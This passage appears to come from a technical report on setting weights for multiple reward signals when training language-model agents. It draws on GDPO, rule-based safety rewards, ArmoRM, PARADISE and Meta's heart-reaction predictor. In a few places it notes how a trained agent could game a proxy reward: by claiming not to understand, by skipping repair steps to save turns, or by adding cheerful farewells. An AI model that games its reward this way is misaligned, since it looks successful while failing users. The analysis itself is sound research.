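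Liu and colleagues' coding experiment shows signs of the same effect. They first rewarded the share of tests passed and used a conditioned length reward, then added a third reward for code that ran without errors. Under GDPO, the pass rate then fell on all four test sets. On Taco, it fell from 48.4% to 45.1%, and the share of faulty programs fell from 36.2% to 28.0%. Under GRPO, the pass rate rose on three of the four sets. With all three rewards, the two methods had similar pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer faulty programs and fewer responses over the length limit.

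Higher weights on the primary reward can offset the dilution, but correlations between rewards make it hard to judge how high to set those weights. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that under GDPO, positively correlated rewards raise each other's influence on the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that the support agent has a task reward and two satisfaction predictors, one for surveys and one for thumbs-up ratings, all normalized and at weight 1. The predictors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with the task reward. The task reward then has 22% of the influence on the total rather than a third, because the company has partly counted the same thing twice.

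Strongly opposed rewards can bring training close to a standstill. For two equally weighted rewards with correlation $\rho$, Ichihara and colleagues' theorem gives each a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the advantage, which is 0.71 when the rewards are uncorrelated and 0.32 at $\rho = -0.8$. In their instruction-following test, one reward model tended to favor long answers, while a second reward favored answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO moved Qwen's scores on the two from 5.55 and 0.42 to 5.51 and 0.44, whereas GRPO moved them to 5.81 and 0.36. They regard staying near the starting point as the right outcome when both goals matter equally. A developer who would accept lengths further from the reference in return for better answers needs unequal weights, which Ichihara and colleagues left to future work.

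They also tested a simpler method that estimates each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and keeps them fixed during training. Neither this method nor MO-GRPO fell into the readability trap, and MO-GRPO scored only slightly higher. They concluded that a reasonable scale mattered more than normalizing within each group. Fixed divisors also keep the trade-off between rewards the same for every prompt, so a satisfaction gap of 0.01 stays small. However, the method requires an extra measurement before training, and the estimates may not carry over to other material. Ichihara and colleagues found that the statistics differed between kinds of text, which they say makes learning unstable.

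## Choosing fixed weights by judgement, search and labelled comparisons

A developer who knows how a weight enters the update still has to choose its value. The easiest method, which needs no data, is to decide how much of one goal the company would give up for another and express that as a number.

### Stating an exchange rate

In a plain weighted sum, a weight states how much task score one unit of an auxiliary reward is worth. Suppose the company that runs the support agent would accept a 0.03 drop in task score for a 0.05 rise in predicted satisfaction (all figures for the support agent are invented). The satisfaction weight is then 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. If 100 fewer tokens are worth 0.02 of task score, the length penalty is 0.0002 per token.

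The developer can check such a rate against whole replies. At a rate of 0.6, Reply B's lead of 0.4 on satisfaction is worth 0.24, which is less than the 0.30 B loses on the task, so Reply A ranks first. If the support managers read both replies and still prefer B, the rate is wrong.

Normalizing each reward separately, as in GDPO, changes the rate at which satisfaction trades off against task reward. To keep that rate at 0.6, the weight on satisfaction must be $0.6\,\sigma_2/\sigma_1$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the group's standard deviations on the task and satisfaction rewards. If these are 0.2 and 0.1, the weight is 0.3.

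Reading published weights as rates can show how much one reward counts against another. *Hybrid Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) describes a way to add auxiliary rewards to training on preference pairs, and assumes that the designer already knows the weights. Its experiments give a reading-level reward a weight of 0.95 and a safety reward a weight of 0.05. Between the ninth-grade and fourth-grade levels, the reading-level reward rises by 0.2 for each grade by which the text gets simpler. After weighting, one grade is therefore worth 0.19, while the whole range of the safety reward, from worst to best, is worth 0.05. The paper lists the difficulty of weighting the objectives among the method's limitations.

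Most people find it easier to choose between two outcomes than to name a weight. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) therefore use "would you rather" questions to find the weights. Suppose the developer knows only that the satisfaction weight lies between 0 and 2. The first question is whether the company would rather have a task score of 0.80 with satisfaction at 0.60, or 0.70 on both. Choosing the first option means the weight is below 1. The next question compares that same option with a task score of 0.75 and satisfaction at 0.70, and choosing the second option means the weight is above 0.5. Each answer halves the range, so six answers narrow it to about 0.03. With more rewards, each answer rules out part of a region of possible weights, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of rewards.

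Each question concerns a trade-off that earlier answers have not settled, so the answers can never contradict one another, which Shi and Knox count as an advantage. But contradictions are how a developer would notice a mistake, and here one careless answer permanently rules out the right weight. Their paper is theoretical and includes no trials with people.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested a similar idea in simulations of pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. Their method presents pairs of imagined outcomes that differ in at most two features, which they expect to be easier to judge, and picks the pairs on which the weightings still under consideration disagree most. The resulting rewards matched the true reward's ranking of outcomes more closely than rewards that a language model wrote directly.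 Giving that model a very detailed description of the true reward often helped no more than giving it none. All the answers came from a formula or a language model, so the experiments did not test how consistently people would answer.

A simpler survey, in which people rate how important each goal is, gives poor weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated the importance of several attributes of AI responses from 0 to 100, and then rated 29,347 responses. The average importance rating was 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factuality and 80.5 for safety, and 33 people gave the same number to all seven attributes in the analysis. These ratings don't show how much of one attribute people would give up for more of another, because the survey never made them choose.

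Stated priorities also only partly predicted the ratings. People who prioritized an attribute favoured responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on a text measure designed to match it. Concrete requests were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. The participants were users, not developers, but a developer who turns "we care about clarity" into a weight on a readability formula risks the same mismatch. It seems safer to show developers example replies and ask for a rate in the units the reward measures.

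### Sweeps and their cost

In a sweep, the developer trains the agent at several weights, tests each version on prompts kept out of training and picks the best one. This is practical for a single weight. NVIDIA's GDPO experiments tested four values of the length weight, and Meta swept the weight on a predicted user reaction. Each further reward multiplies the number of training runs. A full grid with $L$ levels for each of $k$ weights takes $L^k$ runs, so five weights at four levels take $4^5 = 1{,}024$.

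*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a search over 50 reward functions took about 40 hours on one graphics card, or 48 minutes each. At that rate, 1,024 runs would take 34 days, and a large agent needs far more computing per run. One of the score gaps in the paper was no larger than the variation between random seeds.

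This noise does more damage as the grid grows. If all 1,024 settings were equally good and test scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the best score would still be about 3.2 points too high by chance. The developer therefore has to retrain the leading settings with new seeds and test them on fresh prompts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) also point out in *ENCORE* that developers in earlier work searched for weights on the benchmark dataset itself, which risked leaking test data into the choice.

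Varying one weight at a time cuts the 1,024 runs to 16, with one baseline run and three other levels for each of the five weights, but it misses interactions between weights. For example, a length penalty that is harmless alone may do damage alongside a strong satisfaction reward, if the agent then saves words by leaving out repair steps. Stopping weak runs early also saves computing, but early scores can mislead. In NVIDIA's length experiment, the length reward improved well before correctness did, so an early ranking could have favoured the wrong weight.

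Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a coarse-to-fine search in *EMORL*. It tries three values for each weight, keeps the most promising part of the grid and repeats the process there. For three weights at a precision of 1/32, five rounds of 27 points make 135 evaluations, against 32,768 for the full grid. They also tried Bayesian optimization, which uses past results to choose the next point, but it converged slowly and often got stuck in local optima. The coarse-to-fine search can also miss the best weights if the first round discards the region that contains them. The number of points per round grows quickly with the number of weights, reaching $3^5 = 243$ for five. Each of the 135 evaluations took little compute because it tested a new mixture of already trained models and didn't require a new training run.

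After a sweep, the developer still has to judge trade-offs, such as whether a setting that solves 82% of tickets with a satisfaction score of 0.70 is better than one that solves 79% with a score of 0.78. But they can now compare real outcomes and read the replies behind them.

### Regression on labelled comparisons

A company with a stock of labelled comparisons can estimate the rate from people's choices. The method is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a short list of attribute scores in place of a large network. For each pair of replies, let $d_i$ be the difference in attribute $i$ between the first reply and the second. The model is

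$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i d_i\Big),$$

and logistic regression finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. It has no intercept, because two replies with identical attributes should each win half the time. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses this procedure to recover the priorities behind a language model's choices. It first divides each difference by the attribute's range, and afterwards rescales the coefficients so that the largest is 100.

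In a small example, labelers compare Reply A with Reply B 100 times and choose A 62 times. A scores 0.3 higher on the task and 0.4 lower on satisfaction. In another 100 comparisons, the two replies are equally satisfying and one scores 0.2 higher on the task. Labelers choose that one 73 times. With two weights and two choice rates, the regression can match both rates exactly:

$$0.2\,w_{\text{task}} = \ln\frac{73}{27} \approx 0.99, \qquad 0.3\,w_{\text{task}} - 0.4\,w_{\text{sat}} = \ln\frac{62}{38} \approx 0.49.$$

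The solution is a task weight of about 5.0 and a satisfaction weight of about 2.5. Dividing both by 5 returns the primary reward's weight to 1 and gives satisfaction a weight of 0.5, without anyone having to state that rate.

The division is valid because the overall size of the coefficients measures how consistent the labelers were. If they had held the same priorities but answered less consistently, choosing A 56 times and the better solution 62 times, both coefficients would have been about half as large and their ratio would have been the same. If the labelers were perfectly consistent, the coefficients would grow without limit, so practitioners usually add a penalty on large values. The fitted size therefore does not indicate how strong the rewards should be relative to the KL penalty.

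Comparisons also cannot establish whether either reply was good enough to send, because they determine only differences between scores. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) solves this by letting labelers reject all the replies offered, which gives the scores a fixed zero point.

Attributes that move together cause a harder problem. Reply B is not only more satisfying than A but also shorter. Suppose it is 100 tokens shorter, and that in all the company's data an extra 0.4 of satisfaction comes with 100 fewer tokens. The regression can then determine only the combined pull of the two, which in the example is $0.4 \times 2.5 = 1.0$. Three very different sets of coefficients fit the choices equally well:

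| Satisfaction | Brevity, per 100 tokens saved | Combined pull towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

An agent trained with the weights in the second row would learn to be curt, and one trained with those in the third would learn to write long, pleasing replies. A penalty on large coefficients would pick out a single set of weights, but the choice would depend on the units of measurement. More data of the same kind would not help. The company needs comparisons in which warmth and brevity conflict, such as a warm long reply against a terse short one.

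Leaving length out of the regression would only hide the problem, because satisfaction would absorb its effect. In real ratings, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that length, formatting and refusal language, which the importance survey had not covered, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the text measures of the attributes it did cover. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt to a reward model as explicit features, so that their effects are at least visible.

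The estimate also depends on what the labelers notice. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats each label as a measurement filtered by attention. If labelers rarely notice a missing safety warning, the fitted weight on warnings will be low, even if all of them would want the warning after careful reading. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), fitting one score to labels from different people does not recover a neutral human preference, because the score depends partly on how the developers sampled the labelers and the pairs. If half of the customers want detail and half want brevity, the length coefficient may be near zero although everyone cares about length.

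### Fitting weights to a written policy

OpenAI used comparisons in a different way in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started from a written policy on how a chatbot should treat unsafe requests, and fitted weights that would enforce it. They broke the policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of a response. These probabilities, together with five summary classes from ideal to disallowed, gave between 18 and 23 features $\phi_i$, depending on whether the right reaction was a firm refusal, a gentle refusal or compliance. The total reward was

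$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i,$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

For each of about 6,700 prompts, they generated four responses of known rank. A prompt that called for refusal might get one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content. They then chose the weights to minimize the average, over pairs, of

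$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big).$$

This hinge loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point. If the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 2.0 and a clean refusal 0.5 (invented scores), the refusal needs a 2.5-point advantage from the rules to bring the loss to zero. Because the helpfulness score enters at a fixed size and the rule weights must be large enough to outweigh it, the procedure determines the overall size of the weights. In ordinary logistic regression on the attributes, that size depends on how consistent the labelers are.

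Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. Before any reinforcement learning, Mu and colleagues could also count how often the total reward still ranked a flawed response above the ideal one. In a sweep, the developer learns of such errors only after training.

To compare the trained model with one trained on helpfulness data alone and one whose data included human safety labels, team members judged replies from all three without knowing which model had written them.

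| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it weights them equally. A company that could tolerate no disallowed content would choose the second row. The rule-trained model's lead over the helpfulness-only model is 1.3 points here, but it was much wider on unsafe prompts from real chat logs, where an automatic check found no disallowed content in 96.0% of the rule-trained model's replies, compared with 69.3% for the helpfulness-only model. The rule-trained model had also learned from examples of ideal responses before reinforcement learning, so its advantage is not due to the weights alone.

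Mu and colleagues also set the weights by judgement instead of fitting them. They gave the five classes evenly spaced weights from 1 for ideal to −1 for disallowed, and in a second run multiplied all of them by 10. The hand-set weights generally led to more refusals of safe requests than the fitted ones, though they could also make the model safer. With the larger weights, the model was about as safe as the one trained on human labels and refused far fewer safe requests, so sensible hand-set weights were a workable starting point. Changing the ratio of requests the model should refuse to those it should answer also shifted the balance between safety and refusing safe requests, even with the weights unchanged.

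The ranked responses came from OpenAI's own policy, so fitting the weights to them could only make the reward agree with that policy. Users might have preferred a different policy, and the fit could not test for that.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

A single set of weights applies equally to a billing question and a report of a smoking appliance, although safety matters much more in the second. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights change with the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues first trained a model to predict 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They then added a small gating network that takes the prompt as input and outputs non-negative weights that sum to one. They trained this network on pairwise preferences with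 the Bradley–Terry loss and kept the rest of the model frozen.

Most of the 19 ratings rose with verbosity, and non-negative weights cannot cancel a bias that nearly all the ratings share. So Wang, Xiong and colleagues replaced each rating $r_i$ with $r_i - \lambda_i r_{\text{verbose}}$, choosing $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted rating had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This treats everything a rating shares with length as bias, so if longer answers really are more helpful on some prompts, the correction removes some of that helpfulness from the rating too.

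ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the response that people preferred. A conventional Bradley–Terry model of the same size, which supplied ArmoRM's starting parameters, scored 83.6. The gain came mainly from difficult chat comparisons and reasoning, and the conventional model did slightly better on ordinary chat. The two models differ in both training data and structure, so the result does not show how much the gating network contributed. Wang, Xiong and colleagues did not train a policy with ArmoRM.

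The gate takes only the prompt as input, which is useful for such training. All rollouts for a prompt get the same weights, and the policy cannot shift the weights in its favour through its reply.

### Weights from the spread of ratings

In work presented in 2026, Li and colleagues compared prompt-dependent weights with fixed ones in the same reward model. On RewardBench's safety tasks, the gating network that set the prompt-dependent weights reached 86.0% accuracy, and equal weights reached 85.5%. Their method, ENCORE, reached 88.5% with fixed weights and no further training.

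ENCORE sets weights from how each safety rule's ratings are distributed. A language model rated the responses in about 70,000 pairs against ten rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule $k$, Li and colleagues computed the entropy $H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z)\log p_k(z)$, where $p_k(z)$ is the share of responses that got rating $z$. It is zero if all ratings are the same and highest if all values are equally common. The weights are

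$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

with the temperature $\tau$ set to 2. For two rules with entropies of 1 and 2, this gives weights of 0.62 and 0.38.

The method penalizes entropy because rules with higher entropy agreed less often with human preferences, with correlations of −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. Li and colleagues add a theorem that the regression weight of a maximally entropic rule stays near zero, but the proof assumes that such a rule does not rate better responses higher, which does not follow from high entropy. A rule that gives 1 to the preferred response in every pair and 0 to the other is always right, yet half its ratings are ones and half are zeros, which is the highest entropy possible with two values. Conversely, a rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, although it cannot separate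 any two responses.

So ENCORE relies on a correlation across ten safety rules, and a developer with other rewards would have to check that the correlation holds for them. Most of the benchmark gain came from one of the five safety tasks, where accuracy was 79.4% with equal weights and 91.9% with ENCORE. But ENCORE also beat equal weights with a different starting model, by 83.1% to 77.7%. As with ArmoRM, these tests cover only the reward model's rankings, not the behaviour of an agent trained with it.

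### Postponing the choice

A developer can also leave the weights open until training is over. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed training one copy of a model on each reward and then averaging the copies' parameters. With parameters $\theta_1$ from the task reward and $\theta_2$ from the satisfaction reward, the combined model is

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2.$$

Here $\lambda$ mixes networks and is not a reward weight, though it serves a similar purpose. Two training runs give a range of models, and the developer only needs to run a test to try each value of $\lambda$. The paper reports that the method efficiently produced Pareto-optimal models on various large tasks.

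Lambert's formula for the optimal policy shows what an ideal mixture would look like. If each specialist is optimal for its own reward under the same $\beta$ and the same reference model, then

$$\pi_1(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_2(y\mid x)^{\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(((1-\lambda)r_1 + \lambda r_2)/\beta\big),$$

and this is exactly the optimal policy for the weighted sum. For the support agent, with the three replies equally likely at the start and $\beta = 0.1$, the task specialist sends A 82% of the time and the satisfaction specialist sends B 87% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined policy sends A 27%, B 44% and C 29% of the time. Passing half of the tickets to each specialist would send C only 13% of the time. Multiplying probabilities favours the reply that neither specialist considers bad.

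Averaging parameters only approximates this product, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its parameters. The approximation should be worst when the specialists' parameters differ a lot. In 2025, Kong and colleagues reported that both averaging parameters and combining the models' token scores performed poorly when objectives differed a lot. They instead mixed the models' last internal layer and used their coarse-to-fine search to find the proportions.

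The task was to write short therapist-like reflections, with rewards for reflection, empathy and fluency. Training the three specialists took about 17,500 examples and 6,600 seconds, while one joint run with equal weights took about 23,400 examples and 6,000 seconds. After roughly as much training as one point in a sweep requires, the researchers could try any mixture of the specialists, and the result was comparable with joint training. At deployment, however, each new token needs a pass through all three specialists. The model had only 220 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to large agents.

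Another way to postpone the choice is to include the weights in the policy's input. During training, the developer draws a new set of weights for each prompt, writes them into the prompt and uses them to compute the total reward. After training, an operator can ask for a satisfaction weight of 0.3 on one product line and 0.8 on another without retraining the policy.

With GRPO, all rollouts in a group must share the same weights, or the advantages would partly reflect which rollouts were given larger weights. Even with shared weights, dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the weight out of the advantage. This happens when every rollout in the group fails the task, and the update is then practically the same whether the prompt asked for a weight of 0.3 or 0.8. A policy trained mostly on such groups would learn to ignore the weight in the prompt. Dividing by a fixed constant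 instead avoids this.

Both approaches move work from training to testing. A company that lets operators choose any weight between 0 and 1 has to know how the agent behaves across the whole range, including at settings no one has yet tried on real customers.

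## Turning operator satisfaction data into weights

People who use and run a deployed agent leave evidence of how satisfied they are when they press a thumbs-up, add an emoji, answer a survey, write a complaint or stop coming back. These operator satisfaction data come from people with a real problem to solve, and a developer can use them in two ways. The developer can use regression to estimate how much satisfaction depends on things the reward already measures, such as task success and conversation length, and then use the coefficients as weights. Or the developer can train a model to predict satisfaction and add its score as an auxiliary reward, though someone still has to choose the weight of that score.

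### Who leaves feedback

Most users leave no explicit feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied Meta's chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users can hold a finger on a message to add a heart, called a Love reaction, but only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. For *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) built a research chat site with up and down buttons and encouraged visitors to press them, but still collected too few votes for a good training signal. Asking more insistently may also annoy users, a risk of requesting explicit feedback that Li, Park and colleagues (2021) warn about in *DEUS*, a paper on digital assistants.

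The few who respond are not a fair sample of all conversations. Hearts on Meta's chatbot clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them while saying goodbye. A message without a heart may have served its reader perfectly well. If only satisfied people react, the probability of a reaction to reply $y$ is

$$P(\text{reaction}\mid x,y) = P(\text{satisfied}\mid x,y)\times P(\text{reaction}\mid \text{satisfied},x,y).$$

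Suppose that a complete repair procedure satisfies 80% of the support agent's customers, and 1% of those satisfied customers react. A warm farewell satisfies 60%, and 3% of those react (all figures for the support agent are invented). The reaction rates are then 0.8% and 1.8% of all customers, so the farewell looks more than twice as good as the repair procedure, even though it satisfied fewer people.

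Usage records cover everyone, including people who never press a feedback button, but they arrive late and are hard to interpret. A customer who doesn't contact support again may have a working appliance or may have given up.

Most studies, including all those below, measure the satisfaction of end users, not of the businesses that deploy the agent. Their interests can differ. Reply B's voucher, for example, pleases the customer but costs the company money. A support manager also cares about refunds, repeat contacts and how many tickets reach human staff. Businesses also supply few ratings. If 200 of them each rate the agent once a quarter, and the ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the average has a standard error of roughly 0.07 points. But each rating covers thousands of conversations, so we can't tell which replies led to it.

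### Regressing satisfaction on success and cost

Developers of telephone dialogue systems faced this problem in the 1990s. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) discusses two agents that gave train times. One asked callers to confirm each detail, while the other moved on and relied on callers to object. The first agent succeeded more often, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and the developers had no way to tell whether success or speed mattered more. The PARADISE framework (Paradigm for Dialogue System Evaluation) uses callers' satisfaction to decide which matters more.

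The method scores each dialogue as

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal N(c_i), \qquad \mathcal N(x) = \frac{x-\bar x}{\sigma_x}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is task success corrected for chance, and each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances. $\mathcal N$ converts each quantity to standard deviations from its mean, so that seconds, turns and success rates are on the same scale. Callers complete set tasks and fill in a survey, and a linear regression of satisfaction on success and costs then gives $\alpha$ and the $w_i$.

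Walker and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical data from 16 callers. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances, which callers and agent spend correcting misunderstandings, a weight of 0.78. The formula omits total utterances because they correlate with repair utterances at 0.91. With these weights, the less successful agent scores higher. Its mean success, measured by $\kappa$, is 0.66 against the cautious agent's 0.83, but it needs only 10 repair utterances, compared with 27. A company that counts an unsolved ticket as a failure, however pleasant the conversation, could not adopt such weights unchanged.

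The coefficients also need converting before they can multiply raw rewards. Suppose a regression on the support agent's tickets gives success a standardized coefficient of 0.45 and turns one of −0.20. Success is 0 or 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and turns have a standard deviation of 4. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

$$\frac{0.45}{0.4} = 1.125 \text{ per success}, \qquad \frac{0.20}{4} = 0.05 \text{ per turn}, \qquad \frac{1.125}{0.05} = 22.5.$$

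One solved ticket is therefore worth 22.5 turns. If success keeps a weight of 1, the penalty is about 0.044 per turn. A developer who forgot the conversion and applied 0.20/0.45 to raw turns would set the penalty at 0.44 per turn, and the agent would then get more reward by abandoning a ticket to save three turns. Normalizing rewards within each group, as GDPO does, requires another conversion, because the number of turns varies more across all tickets than across attempts at the same one.

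### The formula as a training reward

Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used a PARADISE formula to train an agent. ELVIS read people their email over the phone. To collect data, it chose at random among several strategies, for example whether to prompt callers step by step or let them say what they wanted. In all, 73 people made three calls each and completed a short survey after every call. The regression gave

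$$\text{Performance} = 0.27\,\text{Comp} + 0.54\,\text{MRS} - 0.09\,\text{BargeIn\%} + 0.15\,\text{Rejection\%},$$

with every measure normalized. Comp records whether the caller believed the task was complete, and MRS is the mean recognition score, which measures how well the system understood speech. The last two terms are the rates at which callers interrupted and at which ELVIS said it had not understood. The formula explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction, and 38% in dialogues held out from the fit.

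Walker scored each of the 219 dialogues with this formula and treated the score as a reward at the end of the call. She then computed which strategy led to the highest expected reward in each situation. Task completion alone would not have worked as the reward, because callers could finish the tasks with any strategy. The resulting policy prompted callers step by step and immediately started reading the first matching message. Six new callers tried it in 18 dialogues and reported a mean satisfaction of 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 27.5 in the training calls (p = 0.047).

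The features in the reward do not explain this gain well. Recognition, which had the largest coefficient, fell from 0.82 to 0.81. Caller interruptions rose from 3.7 to 7.8 per call, although the reward penalized them, and calls lasted almost a minute longer. Only task completion improved much, from 85% to 94%. Three calls by one person are not independent, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Walker presents the experiment mainly as a test of feasibility and grants that an ordinary comparison of strategies might have been enough at this scale.

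### When a coefficient stops predicting satisfaction

The coefficient on rejections is positive, though few callers enjoy hearing that the system has not understood them. In the training calls where callers took the lead, rejections were twice as frequent as in the step-by-step calls, and satisfaction was lower (25.0 against 28.9). But the coefficient relates rejections to satisfaction among calls with equal recognition scores, and the recognition score already takes rejections into account. Because the two measures overlap, the coefficient on one can change sign while the formula still predicts well. ELVIS had little opportunity to exploit the positive coefficient because it chose only among strategies, but an agent that could choose to claim it had not understood would have earned reward for doing so.

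The support agent's turn penalty could fail for a more common reason, which is that ticket difficulty affects both conversation length and ratings. Suppose easy tickets take 4 turns and get an average rating of 4.5, while hard ones take 12 turns and get 3.7, and that customers don't mind the number of turns at any given difficulty. A regression that leaves out difficulty would still estimate that each extra turn lowers the rating by $(4.5-3.7)/8 = 0.1$ points. An agent that cuts hard tickets from 12 turns to 6 would then gain 0.6 points of predicted satisfaction without making customers any happier, and would make them less happy if it saved those turns by leaving out repair steps. The regression was accurate for the old agent's tickets, where shorter conversations meant easier tickets, but training shortened conversations without making the tickets easier.

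Adding difficulty to the regression helps if someone can measure it. A more reliable check is to shorten replies on a small, randomly chosen share of tickets and compare ratings. Random selection keeps difficulty from biasing the comparison. ELVIS's random choices allow such a comparison between strategies, but not between levels of recognition or rejection, because nobody assigned those levels.

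Walker and colleagues see a benefit in being able to stop collecting ratings once the weights are fitted. This is convenient for evaluation, but in training it removes the only evidence that the features still predict satisfaction. Walker and colleagues also urge caution in applying a fitted formula to other agents. The same caution applies to an agent after reinforcement learning on the formula, because training has made it a different agent.

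### Learning satisfaction from whole conversations

A regression can assign weights only to the features its designers chose to measure. In ELVIS, the formula left 61% of the variation in satisfaction unexplained. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) finds that PARADISE is still a common baseline but is used much less for complex chatbots. A satisfaction predictor removes the need to choose features, because a language model learns to predict the rating directly from the conversation.

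Early attempts lacked the data to set weights from user satisfaction. Jaques and colleagues collected about 45,000 exchanges and screened 30 candidate rewards, such as laughter from the user or questions from the bot, by checking whether each was higher in replies that users had voted up. Conversation length failed the check, although earlier work had treated it as a sign of engagement. They then trained several bots, each on a single reward, and had new users rate them. One bot was trained on the votes themselves, but it did not earn more votes than the others. The bot trained to avoid repetition had the highest overall rating of these bots, 15.5 against 14.5 for the vote-trained bot. With 40 ratings each and margins of error of about 2 points, that difference could be chance. None of the bots scored higher overall than the language model they were trained from, which scored 16.0.

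Han and colleagues at Meta had far more data and began by choosing among feedback signals. They ran a logistic regression of retention on users' first-day feedback, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts that day. They counted users as retained if they were still active 8 to 14 days later. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-ups and 7% lower odds for thumbs-downs. If these figures are used to set weights, a heart is worth about 1.6 thumbs-ups, because $\ln 1.08/\ln 1.05 \approx 1.6$. But people who like the chatbot from the start may both give hearts and come back, so the regression does not show that earning a heart makes anyone stay.

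They chose the heart and trained a version of Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, to predict it. Each of the million training examples contained up to ten turns of history, a prompt, a response and a label $z$, which was 1 if the response had a heart and 0 if it had none. The predictor outputs a probability $p$, and training minimizes

$$-\big[z\log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\big].$$

This differs from fitting a Bradley–Terry model because the labels come from separate conversations and never compare two responses to the same prompt. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by splitting up the pairs in a public dataset of helpfulness comparisons and training on the separate responses. Accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 3%.

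The share of hearts in the training examples was raised from 0.1% to 10% to give the model enough to learn from. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so a predicted 10% corresponds to roughly 0.1% in real traffic. The ranking of responses stays the same, but the gaps between scores change, so a given weight on the score has a different effect.

On later conversations, the predictor scored a response with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in live reaction rates across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. This correlation supports using the predictor to check a new release, but it is weaker evidence that the score will stay accurate once it becomes a reward, because nobody had trained those ten versions to raise the score.

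Han and colleagues knew the predictor had several biases. Users rarely gave a heart to a refusal, even a proper one, so the predictor sometimes scored valid refusals too low. Filtering the training data barely helped, and they left the correction to a separate safety reward. The predictor was also poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and they expected it to improve only tone and style.

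### Three weights on the heart reward

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, both from reward models trained on annotators' comparisons. They compared the versions on fixed test prompts and in a live experiment that randomly assigned users to a version, with at least a million prompts per version.

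| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Predicted hearts (score) | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live hearts, change from weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The live rate rose with the weight, so the predictor still worked at least roughly as a reward. The predictor's average score rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the live rate, but the differences are within the margin of error. The live rate rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

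Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger. These percentages have no clear meaning, because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores can be interpreted, and here the differences are 0.07 and 0.25. If the model's scores are accurate log-odds, a response that scores 0.07 below the baseline beats it in about 48% of comparisons, and one that scores 0.25 below beats it in about 44%.

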